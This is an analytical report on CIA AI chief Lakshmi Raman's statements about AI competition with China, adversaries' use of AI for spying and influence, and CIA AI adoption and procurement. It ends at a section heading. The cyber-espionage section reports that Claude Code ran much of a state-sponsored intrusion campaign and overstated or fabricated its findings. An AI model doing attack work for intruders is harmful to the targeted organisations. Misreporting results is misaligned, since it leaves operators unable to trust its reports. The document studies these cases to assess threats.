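# Lakshmi Raman on competition with China in artificial intelligence for intelligence work

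## Who is Lakshmi Raman, and what has she said about China?

Lakshmi Raman is an officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main US foreign intelligence service and part of the intelligence community, the group of US government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. She has led the CIA's work on artificial intelligence (AI) and has spoken publicly about it since at least 2023. She argues that the agency has to take up AI quickly because adversaries are doing so, while people go on making the decisions. US officials use "adversaries" to mean rival states or groups, most often China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Her argument comes close to what is often called the race argument, which holds that because a rival is adopting AI fast, one must adopt it faster and accept more risk. It is harder to say how far Raman agrees with accepting more risk. An organisation's risk tolerance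 is how much chance of error, leak or misuse it accepts in return for a benefit such as speed.

Lakshmi Raman joined the CIA in 2002 as a software developer, according to her Potomac Officers Club speaker biography. She described her background and career on the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*. She already had a master's degree in computer science when she joined. After some years of writing software, she moved into management, leading larger information technology projects and then data science projects. She later ran enterprise data science, which was responsible for all the agency's data scientists and their tools. Jennifer Ewbank, who then headed the Directorate of Digital Innovation (the CIA's branch for data, software and cyber operations), selected her as director of AI.

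It is less clear when that job began. Raman said on the podcast that her office "stood up in January 2021". GovConWire's *CIA's Lakshmi Raman*, a trade-press report of a speech she gave in 2023, dates the director's post to January 2022. Both dates could be right if the office ran for a year before its head got that title, but a mistake in either source would explain the difference just as well. Her title also varies between sources. The speaker biography has "Director of Artificial Intelligence Innovation", while the podcast introduced her in March 2024 as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, as did Bennet (2024), in *CIA Artificial Intelligence Chief Lakshmi Raman Talks Leveraging Tech*.

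Raman's known views on China date from 2023 to 2025, and it is uncertain whether she still holds the post. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* calls her both AI Director and Chief AI Officer. The article is undated but probably postdates April 2025, when she was still describing a strategy with three pillars. Her other late appearance, at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington, seems to have been in mid-2025. The CIA reorganised about a year later. According to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026), the digital innovation office that Raman had worked under became the Directorate of Mission Systems, with a focus on cybersecurity and data infrastructure. No public report seems to name a successor or announce her departure, and none confirms that she was in post in late 2026.

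### The remarks, in order

The record is limited. Only the podcast has a transcript. For the other talks, reporters and event hosts selected sentences and joined them with paraphrase.

On 16 February 2023 Raman addressed contractors and officials at an AI summit in McLean, Virginia. In GovConWire's paraphrase, she regarded China, Iran and Russia as the most looming competitors and said AI made them more dangerous. The words it quotes from her about China concern nuclear weapons. She said the country was engaged in the "largest ever nuclear force expansion and arsenal diversification in history". GovConWire also paraphrased her as saying that autonomous tools were intensifying China's efforts in space and its aggression in cyberspace. On Iran, she cited a research institute's forecast that the country would be among the top ten producers and users of AI within a decade. She also worried that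 cheaper AI was reaching "smaller foreign governments and non-governmental actors", so the intelligence community had to "move quickly". Her call for speed therefore rested at least as much on the spread of AI as on China.

Seven months later, at Politico's AI & Tech Summit in September 2023, she said of the Chinese, "They are growing every which way." Fox Business quoted the phrase in its headline, *CIA official says China 'growing every which way' on artificial intelligence*. The article also says the agency is watching China's AI programme and worries about how Beijing could use it, but those are the reporter's words. Politico also paraphrased her as speaking of China's undemocratic use of AI, though "undemocratic" may be her word or Politico's. The quotation is weak evidence because the published accounts do not show whether she meant growth in research, spending, surveillance or all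 of these.

The podcast is the best guide to how Raman talks when she isn't being quoted in excerpts, and she does not mention China in it. The episode's page, the CIA's *Spies Supercharged* (2024), dates it to 28 March 2024. Raman said the agency set up her office to "maintain a competitive advantage with respect to AI" over its adversaries. Part of its job is to collect and analyse intelligence on those adversaries' plans for AI. Her main worry was disinformation, specifically that adversaries would use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or code on request) to make convincing fakes for influence operations, which are organised, usually concealed efforts to sway opinion in another country. A similar line on the page, about the need to "seize competitive advantage", is not Raman's but that of Juliane Gallina, then her superior as head of the digital innovation directorate.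 The difference in verbs may not be deliberate, but "maintain" implies that the United States already had an advantage.

One of the hosts then asked whether adversaries gain from having fewer legal limits, such as those protecting their own citizens' privacy. Raman replied that attention to ethics, privacy and civil liberties is "a superpower that we have", because it also makes systems more likely to work as intended. She also pointed to America's varied set of companies, research institutions and startups, and to the heavy private investment that she said keeps the country at the forefront. This fairly confident answer is her fullest statement on the competition itself.

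Raman was more pointed on 11 April 2025, when she gave a keynote and took questions at a summit on modern conflict at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* quotes her as seeing AI "not just as an emerging technology, but as a strategic necessity", and as saying that adversaries "are moving quickly to exploit these technologies". The university's writer reported that she identified China as the primary US competitor in AI. "Primary competitor" is the writer's phrase, but her quoted remarks support it. She said that "Chinese models have closed the quality gap" and that there is "no doubt China is moving rapidly forward". She also ranked China first for the number of AI papers and patents. She wanted the agency to move aggressively, "but also with care", and to know when to keep a human in the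 loop, meaning that a person reviews or decides before an AI system's output takes effect.

The Washington Times (2025) covered the same talk and also includes the "strategic necessity" line. Its story is about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision, and it does not mention China. A reader would have thought the talk was about productivity and the future of espionage, so any single news report is limited evidence of what Raman said.

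The accounts of her later appearances don't mention China either. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, from the Amazon summit, is about oversight and workflows, and the article on the fourth pillar refers to adversaries' AI capabilities without naming China.

Between 2023 and 2025, Raman went from naming China as one of three competitors to treating it as the main one. In 2023 she described AI as something that made existing Chinese threats worse, including the country's nuclear and space programmes. By 2025 she was worried about the quality of Chinese AI itself and cited statistics to support this. Her practical conclusion barely changed. She was already asking the intelligence community to move quickly in February 2023, before most of the evidence she later used existed, and both times she attached conditions about law and human judgment.

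Raman does not use the word "race" in any of her quoted remarks or in the podcast transcript. John Ratcliffe, now the CIA's director, did use it at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, when he told senators, "We've got to win the war, the race on technology" (The Washington Times, 2025). He was answering Senator Mark Warner, and had just named quantum computing as a particular concern. Raman's own term, "competitive advantage", is broader, because an organisation can hold an advantage through better data or more reliable systems without being first to adopt anything. Still, a listener who heard that adversaries are moving quickly and that the agency must move aggressively could reasonably take that to mean a race.

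### Have Chinese models closed the gap?

Raman's Vanderbilt remark is the easiest of her statements about China to check, because she named her source, the AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) shows that the 2025 edition came out on 7 April, four days before her talk. Her wording follows Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Index 2025* (2025), almost phrase for phrase. It states that Chinese models have "rapidly closed the quality gap" and that China continues to lead in publications and patents.

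The same passage begins with the point that the United States still led in producing top models, with 40 notable ones in 2024 against 15 from China and three from Europe. This point is missing from the university's account of Raman's talk, though she may well have made it and had it cut in editing.

The quality claim rests on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a model earns a score. The models here are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) compares the leading American and Chinese models on four tests:

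| Benchmark | What it tests | US lead, end of 2023 (percentage points) | US lead, end of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge across many subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | College-level questions that combine text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

On MMLU, the American lead had almost disappeared. About a tenth of it or less remained in mathematics and programming, and three-fifths remained on MMMU. "Closed" is therefore fair for MMLU, generous for mathematics and programming, and wrong for MMMU. Raman was repeating Stanford's own phrase, and Scientific American also took it literally, reporting that the earlier US lead in model quality had disappeared. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a digest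 for policymakers, was more cautious, describing the United States as leading in many aspects of AI development while competition from China intensified.

Another problem with inferring parity from such tests is that scores bunch together near the top. Once the best models of both countries answer most questions correctly, there is little room for a difference to show, and a harder test may separate them again. The MMMU result may be an example of this, though it could equally reflect a weakness of Chinese models in handling images.

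A benchmark score describes what one model can do on one kind of task, while a count of papers describes how much research a country's institutions publish. A trivial paper adds as much to that count as an important one. The number of patents, which are legal claims to inventions, depends on how readily a patent office grants them and on whether companies prefer to file or keep a method secret. The AI Index shows how far these measures can diverge, since in 2024 the country with the most papers and patents produced fewer than half as many notable models as its rival.

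None of the three measures adoption, which Raman's argument depends on. A Chinese laboratory can match an American one on MMLU while China's intelligence services use its model poorly, and a service with a weaker model can do a lot of damage if it uses that model throughout its work. Her statistics support the claim that capable models are available to Chinese agencies, but they do not show how fast those agencies are adopting them.

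The next edition of the Index reported a similar trend. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The article compares this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, which makes the fall look clearer than it is. The older figures are differences on particular tests, and the range leaves out MMMU, where the gap was 13.5 points. The 2.7% is a single overall figure and probably uses another scale. It is better read as a sign that the models are close, with the Americans ahead, than as a measure of how far the gap has fallen since 2023.

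According to the article, China also accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2% of its AI publications. These shares are so different that they are unlikely to measure the same strength. The United States led in private investment, with $285.9 billion to China's $12.4 billion. That ratio of 23 to one overstates the gap in total investment, because much Chinese money comes from the state. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that Beijing had just set aside nearly $70 billion to subsidise its semiconductor industry.

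Pottinger (2026) also cited statements by Xi Jinping that contrast with Raman's. In April 2025, the month she spoke at Vanderbilt, Xi told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. In October he called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors. Xi had reasons to stress China's weakness, just as a CIA official has reasons to stress its strength. But Xi's and Raman's statements are compatible if the gap in finished models had narrowed while the gap in the underlying hardware had not.

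Evidence from late 2026 fits that reading quite well. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The release of one of them, Kimi K3 from the startup Moonshot AI, had helped put open models and Chinese competition on Congress's agenda by July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). So "closed" was still too strong a word a year and a half after Raman used it. But a lag of months may matter less to an intelligence service than it sounds. Progress has been so fast that a model some months behind the leaders in December 2026 is almost certainly far better than anything either country had in April 2025, and open weights make it available to the smaller governments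 and groups that Raman worried about in 2023.

The gap in computing is much wider. Computing capacity limits how large a model a developer can train and how many copies of it can run at once. China is short of chips rather than energy; the 2026 AI Index, as The Next Web reported, puts it ahead in energy infrastructure. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less work than Nvidia's for the same power. Xi's call for extraordinary measures and the subsidies that followed are consistent with a government that sees the same weakness.

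US officials therefore now talk about chips. In written answers that Semafor reported in February 2026, Joshua Rudd, the nominee to lead the National Security Agency, said China was "aggressively" seeking advanced AI chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons. At the Reagan National Defense Forum on 5 December 2026, Ratcliffe said that the CIA had been monitoring China's attempts to acquire advanced American chip technology. *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (The News International, 2026) paraphrases this remark from Politico's reporting and gives no estimate of how many chips got through. *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance, China concerns* (Sinkewicz, 2026) led with a different part of the appearance, about disclosure rules for people who hold clearances.

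Washington has some control over the size of this gap, because US export policy can speed up or slow down the Chinese progress that an official might cite as a reason for the CIA to hurry. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to approved customers in China. The Washington Times (2025) noted that on the same day the Justice Department announced arrests over a ring smuggling the same chips there. Opponents of tight export controls argue that these controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese competitors.

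People disagree about how China's developers got so close with so much less computing. The dispute is mainly about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. Both companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models.

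Even if the accusations are right, it is unclear how much of China's progress came from distillation. If distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed, the narrow gap Raman described depends partly on access to American models, and blocking that access could widen it again. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers would probably keep most of their gains. Benchmark scores cannot show how much distillation contributed, because a model trained on a rival's answers can score the same as one that was not.

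## How do adversaries use AI for spying and influence?

Raman's case for speed depends on what adversaries do with AI. On the CIA's podcast in 2024, she warned of convincing fakes, including video and audio, and said that AI could make cybersecurity harder. She said it was already improving phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. She added that hackers were tuning large language models specifically to write malware, which is software that damages or spies on a computer. She seems to have taken the cyber examples from news stories rather than from the agency's own intelligence.

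Raman added that the same models can help defenders, for example by finding signs of an attack in large amounts of data. Jessica Brandt made a similar point in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, describing AI as "supercharging offense and defense". Raman did not say which side gains more. If defenders gain more, the spread of AI is less alarming than her list suggests, though the CIA would still have good reason to adopt it.

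By April 2025, Raman's list of threats had grown. According to Vanderbilt University, those that kept her up at night included cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and AI-assisted drug production. The university's article doesn't explain how AI would contribute to any of them. In surveillance, AI can sort through more messages, images and location data than any human staff could read. Its role in drug production is less clear. She may have meant the chemistry of new synthetic drugs or better-run trafficking, and whether she was right can't be determined from evidence about espionage and influence.

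Most of these threats existed before AI. Raman says AI makes the fakes more convincing and gives smaller governments and groups access to the tools. There is very strong public evidence that adversaries use AI, fairly good evidence that it makes their operations cheaper or larger, and little evidence that it makes them more effective.

### Cyber-espionage

Anthropic detected the best-documented intrusion campaign in mid-September 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, to break into computer networks and steal information. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

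People chose the targets. Claude then scanned networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected and tested passwords, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. A person had to approve the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on a pace that reached several operations per second, far too fast for someone typing instructions one at a time.

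The results were less impressive than the automation. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. A handful of intrusions from 30 attempts may still be worthwhile for a spy service, since access to one government agency could justify the whole effort. But Anthropic had no figure for what a human team would have achieved against the same targets. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that AI saved labour and let the group attack many organisations at once, but only weak evidence that it made any single attack more likely to succeed.

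The case is also relevant to Raman's worry about smaller states and groups. The attackers relied mostly on open-source security-testing tools and wrote their own software to connect them to Claude. Other groups could probably copy this approach more easily than they could build a stock of secret hacking tools, and Anthropic thinks less experienced and poorer groups may now manage attacks on this scale. But the group it caught was well resourced, so the case does not show that a poor one could do the same.

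Anthropic did not publish its reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state. Those reasons may be good, since the company could see account records that outsiders cannot, and publishing them may have helped other hackers hide. But readers have to take the attribution on trust, and Chinese officials routinely reject such accusations.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 8 September 2026 that AI could cut the time needed for attacks from "hundreds of hours of manual labor" until recently to "hours, if not minutes". The trade publication MeriTalk reported that he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the main state threats in cyberspace and that, like Raman, he said AI could also strengthen defences.

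Anthropic's account partly supports this. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. So "hours" is accurate for Claude's time and "minutes" for the person's, at least for single stages. A whole operation has many stages, some of which ran over several days.

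Ellis's "hundreds of hours" is harder to check, because Anthropic did not measure how long skilled hackers would have needed for the same work. Its overall estimate suggests a smaller saving than he described. If people still did 10 to 20% of a job that once took 200 hours, they would spend roughly 20 to 40 hours on it, though a share of the effort is not necessarily the same share of the hours. Models have improved greatly since September 2025, and Ellis presumably sees classified cases, so he could well be right about 2026. The public evidence supports a large saving in labour, but not the full reduction he claimed.

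Most of the other public evidence on cyber-espionage describes more ordinary uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had sought ChatGPT's help with phishing. It found that malicious users were generally adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, examined China's online attempts to recruit government employees, soldiers and researchers as sources. FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence Operations* (2025) concludes that commercial AI tools can increase the speed, scale "and possibly the success" of such work. The caution about success is warranted, because success is much harder to observe than speed or scale.

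### Influence operations

The fullest view inside a Chinese influence business comes from 399 pages of internal documents leaked from GoLaxy, a data and AI company in Beijing. In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to the documents to Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how Goldstein brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist, who was at first very sceptical. The university later released the archive as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

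GoLaxy's staff wrote about a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. It is meant to gather social media posts, build profiles of individual users, and have AI write messages suited to each one. Invented online personas would deliver the messages and adapt to the replies. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) describes the collection of 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat alone. The company also claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 American political and public figures.

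These numbers measure how much data GoLaxy says it collects, not how much influence it has. In Hong Kong, the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. In December 2023, before Taiwan's election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports, citing an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, that GoLaxy also designed its system to monitor Taiwan's politicians. But The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically, or how well any of the campaigns worked.

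The known results are modest. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's policy, but public opposition still forced the government to change course. The Taiwanese party that Beijing opposed stayed in power, though weakened, and former officials and experts disagree about whether the campaign worked. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

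Goldstein and Benson were more certain. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they described a new era in which AI-generated narratives shift politics without drawing attention, and wrote that GoLaxy was already running such operations. The documents are a problem for this reading because most are undated and the rest come mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy's website later mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model that became widely known only in early 2025. The recorded campaigns therefore largely predate the technology that most worries the two researchers, and the company may be able to do more now than those campaigns show.

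GoLaxy denied that it was building a bot network or had done any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It also said it had no affiliation with the government, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded it. Former US officials told The New York Times that American spy agencies had information confirming that GoLaxy worked for Chinese intelligence. Defense One (2025) noted that there was no public confirmation of direct government control.

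OpenAI's disclosures are better evidence about effects, because its investigators also looked at what happened to the material outside ChatGPT. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had banned. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

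The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work, writing reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. People did most of the campaign's other work. The operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who produced much of its research themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI identified the operators as Russian from their use of the language and their apparent location. It also saw signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but did not formally attribute the campaign to a specific group.

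At least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the episode that spread furthest, which began in Peru. The operatives reported that they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The deception had a real effect, but it depended on impersonating officials, and AI does not seem to have been essential. The operatives also took credit in their reports for events they had not caused, so their claims of success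 are unreliable.

The Iranian operators relied on AI more directly. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI traced the accounts to Iran but could not identify who was behind them, though it thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire.

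Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thought an Iranian operation like this would have struggled much more a few years earlier. This is probably the best public evidence that AI has made an influence operation more effective as well as cheaper. But it shows only that the articles were published, not that they persuaded anyone, and at least one of the sites, the community section of Daily Kos, lets anyone post without prior review. The failure of the comments is just as informative, because there was little sign that anyone read them, even though AI makes comments almost free to produce.

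OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Its Chinese cases suggest something similar. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted ten operations in three months, four of them probably from China, including one that used ChatGPT to write short comments. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the company judged the wider effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", which suggests that AI had not yet removed the need for substantial resources.

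There is less evidence about fake video, one of the threats Raman described in 2024. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* reports that China-linked operators spread deepfakes (AI-made videos that imitate real people) of politicians in Canada and the Philippines whom they saw as critical of China. The operators may not have made the videos themselves, and counting such cases would not show whether voters believed the videos.

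The companies' evidence is limited because each company can observe only the use of its own products. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, found that Russian influence networks depend largely on tools available on the open market, while Chinese ones can already use capable domestic models. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore likely to miss more of China's activity than of Russia's. They may also catch mainly careless operators, because an intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with either company.

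### Military intelligence and surveillance

Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined research articles, patent applications and purchasing records connected with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA has designed systems that use generative AI to process satellite images and write reports from public information, and it has probably bought such technology. It very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. In one 2024 project, military and civilian researchers adapted a model from the American company Meta for intelligence work using public sources.

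This evidence bears more directly on Raman's claim about adoption than any benchmark score does. But a patent application shows only that someone had a design, and a purchase does not show that analysts rely on the product. Haver did not test the systems and warned that companies selling them have reason to exaggerate. The study leaves open how far the PLA will integrate generative AI into its intelligence work and how effective it will be.

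Chinese military researchers also have doubts about using AI for intelligence. The team that adapted Meta's model warned that current models make up too much to be used directly on public sources. Others have a worry similar to Raman's, that foreign rivals will use AI to fake technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. Haver adds that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make the PLA's analysis less objective. That risk gives some support to Raman's view that America's legal and ethical limits are an advantage, though bias is only one way an intelligence system can fail.

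Claims from Chinese companies about tracking American forces warrant similar caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one firm boasted of locating more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials and former analysts doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications, although one official said the intent was worrying even if the capability was not there yet. Many ships and aircraft broadcast their positions openly, so a long list of sightings is poor evidence that the firm could find a warship whose crew was trying to hide it.

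## How does the competition shape what the CIA builds, and how fast?

At Vanderbilt in April 2025, Raman described three "pillars" of her AI strategy. Vanderbilt University lists them as AI as an intelligence topic, AI as a "mission enabler", and AI as a capability that needs strong governance. GovCIO Media & Research describes them in more practical terms: understanding adversaries' AI, using AI to improve the CIA's internal operations, and managing the technology through standards, testing and control of spending.

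Raman later announced a fourth pillar at a workshop in Washington. It directly supports the agency's core missions of analysis, intelligence collection, counterintelligence (work against foreign spies) and covert action on the president's orders. GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from AI Building Blocks* (2025) dates the workshop to 2025, so she probably announced the pillar between mid-April and the end of that year.

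The first pillar, tracking adversaries' AI, is the only one that depends on rivals by definition. It is also where competition with China has most clearly changed the CIA's work. In a speech on 9 April 2026, Ellis, the deputy director, said the agency had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, including how China uses advanced AI (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He gave no starting figure, so the number of added reports is unknown, and a count of reports doesn't measure their quality.

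The second pillar would exist without China, because the CIA would still have far more to read than its staff could manage. In June 2024 Raman told an Amazon Web Services summit that the agency has to go through vast amounts of information every day to advise policymakers. According to MeriTalk, it was using AI to translate, transcribe and filter this material, including news from around the world. The CIA's work in data science also began in the 2010s, well before Chinese models came close to American ones.

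Much of the third pillar comes from domestic law and policy. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA, Treasury CAIOs Talk Leadership, Governance Priorities* places Raman's remarks on governance in the context of White House requirements that agencies name chief AI officers. She stressed spending public money efficiently. She also regards good governance as a competitive advantage, but the CIA would have to account for its money and obey privacy law whatever China did.

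The fourth pillar is harder to classify. Its four missions are much older than the competition over AI, but collection and counterintelligence are largely directed at rivals, so China can affect how urgently the CIA applies AI to them. If the second pillar already treated AI as an aid to the missions, the fourth may be more a change of emphasis than a new kind of work. Raman presented it as a strategic shift from having AI available to using it in the missions' daily work.

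### The tools and the training

Raman's office built a central platform on which the agency can run AI models, so that each team does not have to set up its own computers and software. It also built a searchable catalogue of tools and datasets, which lets a team find out whether another office has already built what it needs. Raman has argued that without a chief AI officer to coordinate such work, adoption becomes fragmented and offices duplicate one another's efforts.

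Her team also helped set up an AI Learning Center inside the agency and started partnerships with universities. She wanted the training to reach everyone from general staff to senior leaders. Training matters more as the tools spread to officers who have never used a language model and may not know, as a data scientist probably would, that it can invent facts.

Some generative AI tools were already running on the CIA's top-secret systems by April 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they could summarise documents, help officers search, and suggest ideas. One use was to help analysts find counter-assumptions to their own arguments. This is a sensible use for an unreliable tool, since an analyst can easily discard a bad objection, while a mistake in a summary may go unnoticed if nobody reads the original.

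The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects publicly available information, had also deployed a tool for officers across the intelligence community. Raman said it let them benefit from commercially available information much faster than they could by hand. She later said the agency had seen "measurable increases in productivity" from AI, but GovCIO Media & Research's account of the talk includes no measurements. Summarising and search plausibly save time, but the public record does not show how much.

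At the workshop where she announced the fourth pillar, Raman said the agency was moving from the "democratization" of AI to its "commoditization". By the first she meant giving data scientists and developers easy access to AI, and by the second having it "available all the time", so that officers can build it into their daily work. She seems to have meant something close to a utility such as electricity, which people use without making special arrangements, rather than a commodity in the economic sense, a good that is much the same whoever sells it. The change is substantial because it could extend the use of AI from a few specialists who asked for it to the whole workforce.

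Most of that technology has to come from companies. Raman told the Vanderbilt audience that the CIA is not a research organisation and needs both academia and industry. At the workshop she said the agency had to be ready to bring in private industry's work "as quickly as possible", mainly because the technology is changing so fast. That argument would hold even if China made no progress, because a tool that takes years to arrive will be out of date. Competition with China strengthens it only if Chinese agencies take up new tools faster than the CIA does, and there is little public evidence on that. Haver's finding that the Chinese military very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly is probably the best evidence.

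By about mid-2025, Raman had also identified accreditation as one cause of delay. The CIA has to check a new system's security and authorise its use before it can run on the agency's networks. "We certainly don't want to be slowed down by an accreditation process," she said, adding that the agency still needed to be safe. She proposed using AI and automation to speed up the process while keeping people involved.

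### Faster purchases

A year later, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe (2026), gave figures for the delay in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, the prepared text of a speech on 30 June. He said that acquiring a new piece of technology for the whole agency had taken as long as 24 months on average, and that a security assessment then took at least nine more. The full process often lasted three years or longer. The agency's new goal is to complete most acquisitions within six months.

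The CIA announced the new acquisition framework on 9 February 2026. It vets suppliers centrally, which presumably saves offices from repeating the same checks, and it simplifies the authorisation of information technology. Ratcliffe also said the agency was delegating decisions to the lowest possible level. Defense One (2026) reported that Efstathia Fragogiannis led the effort. She had worked at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, and joined the CIA as procurement chief in November 2025.

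As evidence of progress, Ratcliffe cited nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which he said would previously have taken several years. This is encouraging but not very informative. A licence for one piece of software and a new system for the whole agency could each count as one acquisition, and he did not say how many involved AI. The public launch was less than five months before the speech, so some of the purchases may have begun under the old rules. The total also doesn't measure how long a typical purchase took.

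It is also unclear whether the six-month goal includes the security assessment. In CIA (2026), the press release on the framework, the agency promises to shorten the time between defining a requirement and receiving "operating authority", the permission to run a system. That period would normally include the assessment. But Ratcliffe gave the goal for "acquisitions" just after describing the acquisition and the assessment as separate stages. If the goal covers both, the CIA wants to cut the total time from at least 33 months to six. If it covers only the purchase and the assessment still takes nine months, an officer would wait about 15 months for a new tool.

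Accounts differ on China's role in these changes. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026) presents the framework as an effort to compete better with China, while the CIA's release does not mention the country. According to Defense One, a CIA official told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that the framework was a response to slow government procurement. Ratcliffe linked China and technology more loosely, saying he had put emerging technologies "right up there with China as our top priority". The competition probably made a faster process easier to justify, but the old one was slow enough to need changing anyway.

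No public account credits Raman with the reform, and Ratcliffe does not mention her in his prepared text. Her complaint about accreditation came first, and both officials wanted commercial tools sooner. But many officials and companies complain about slow government purchasing, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that she influenced the changes.

### What a delay costs

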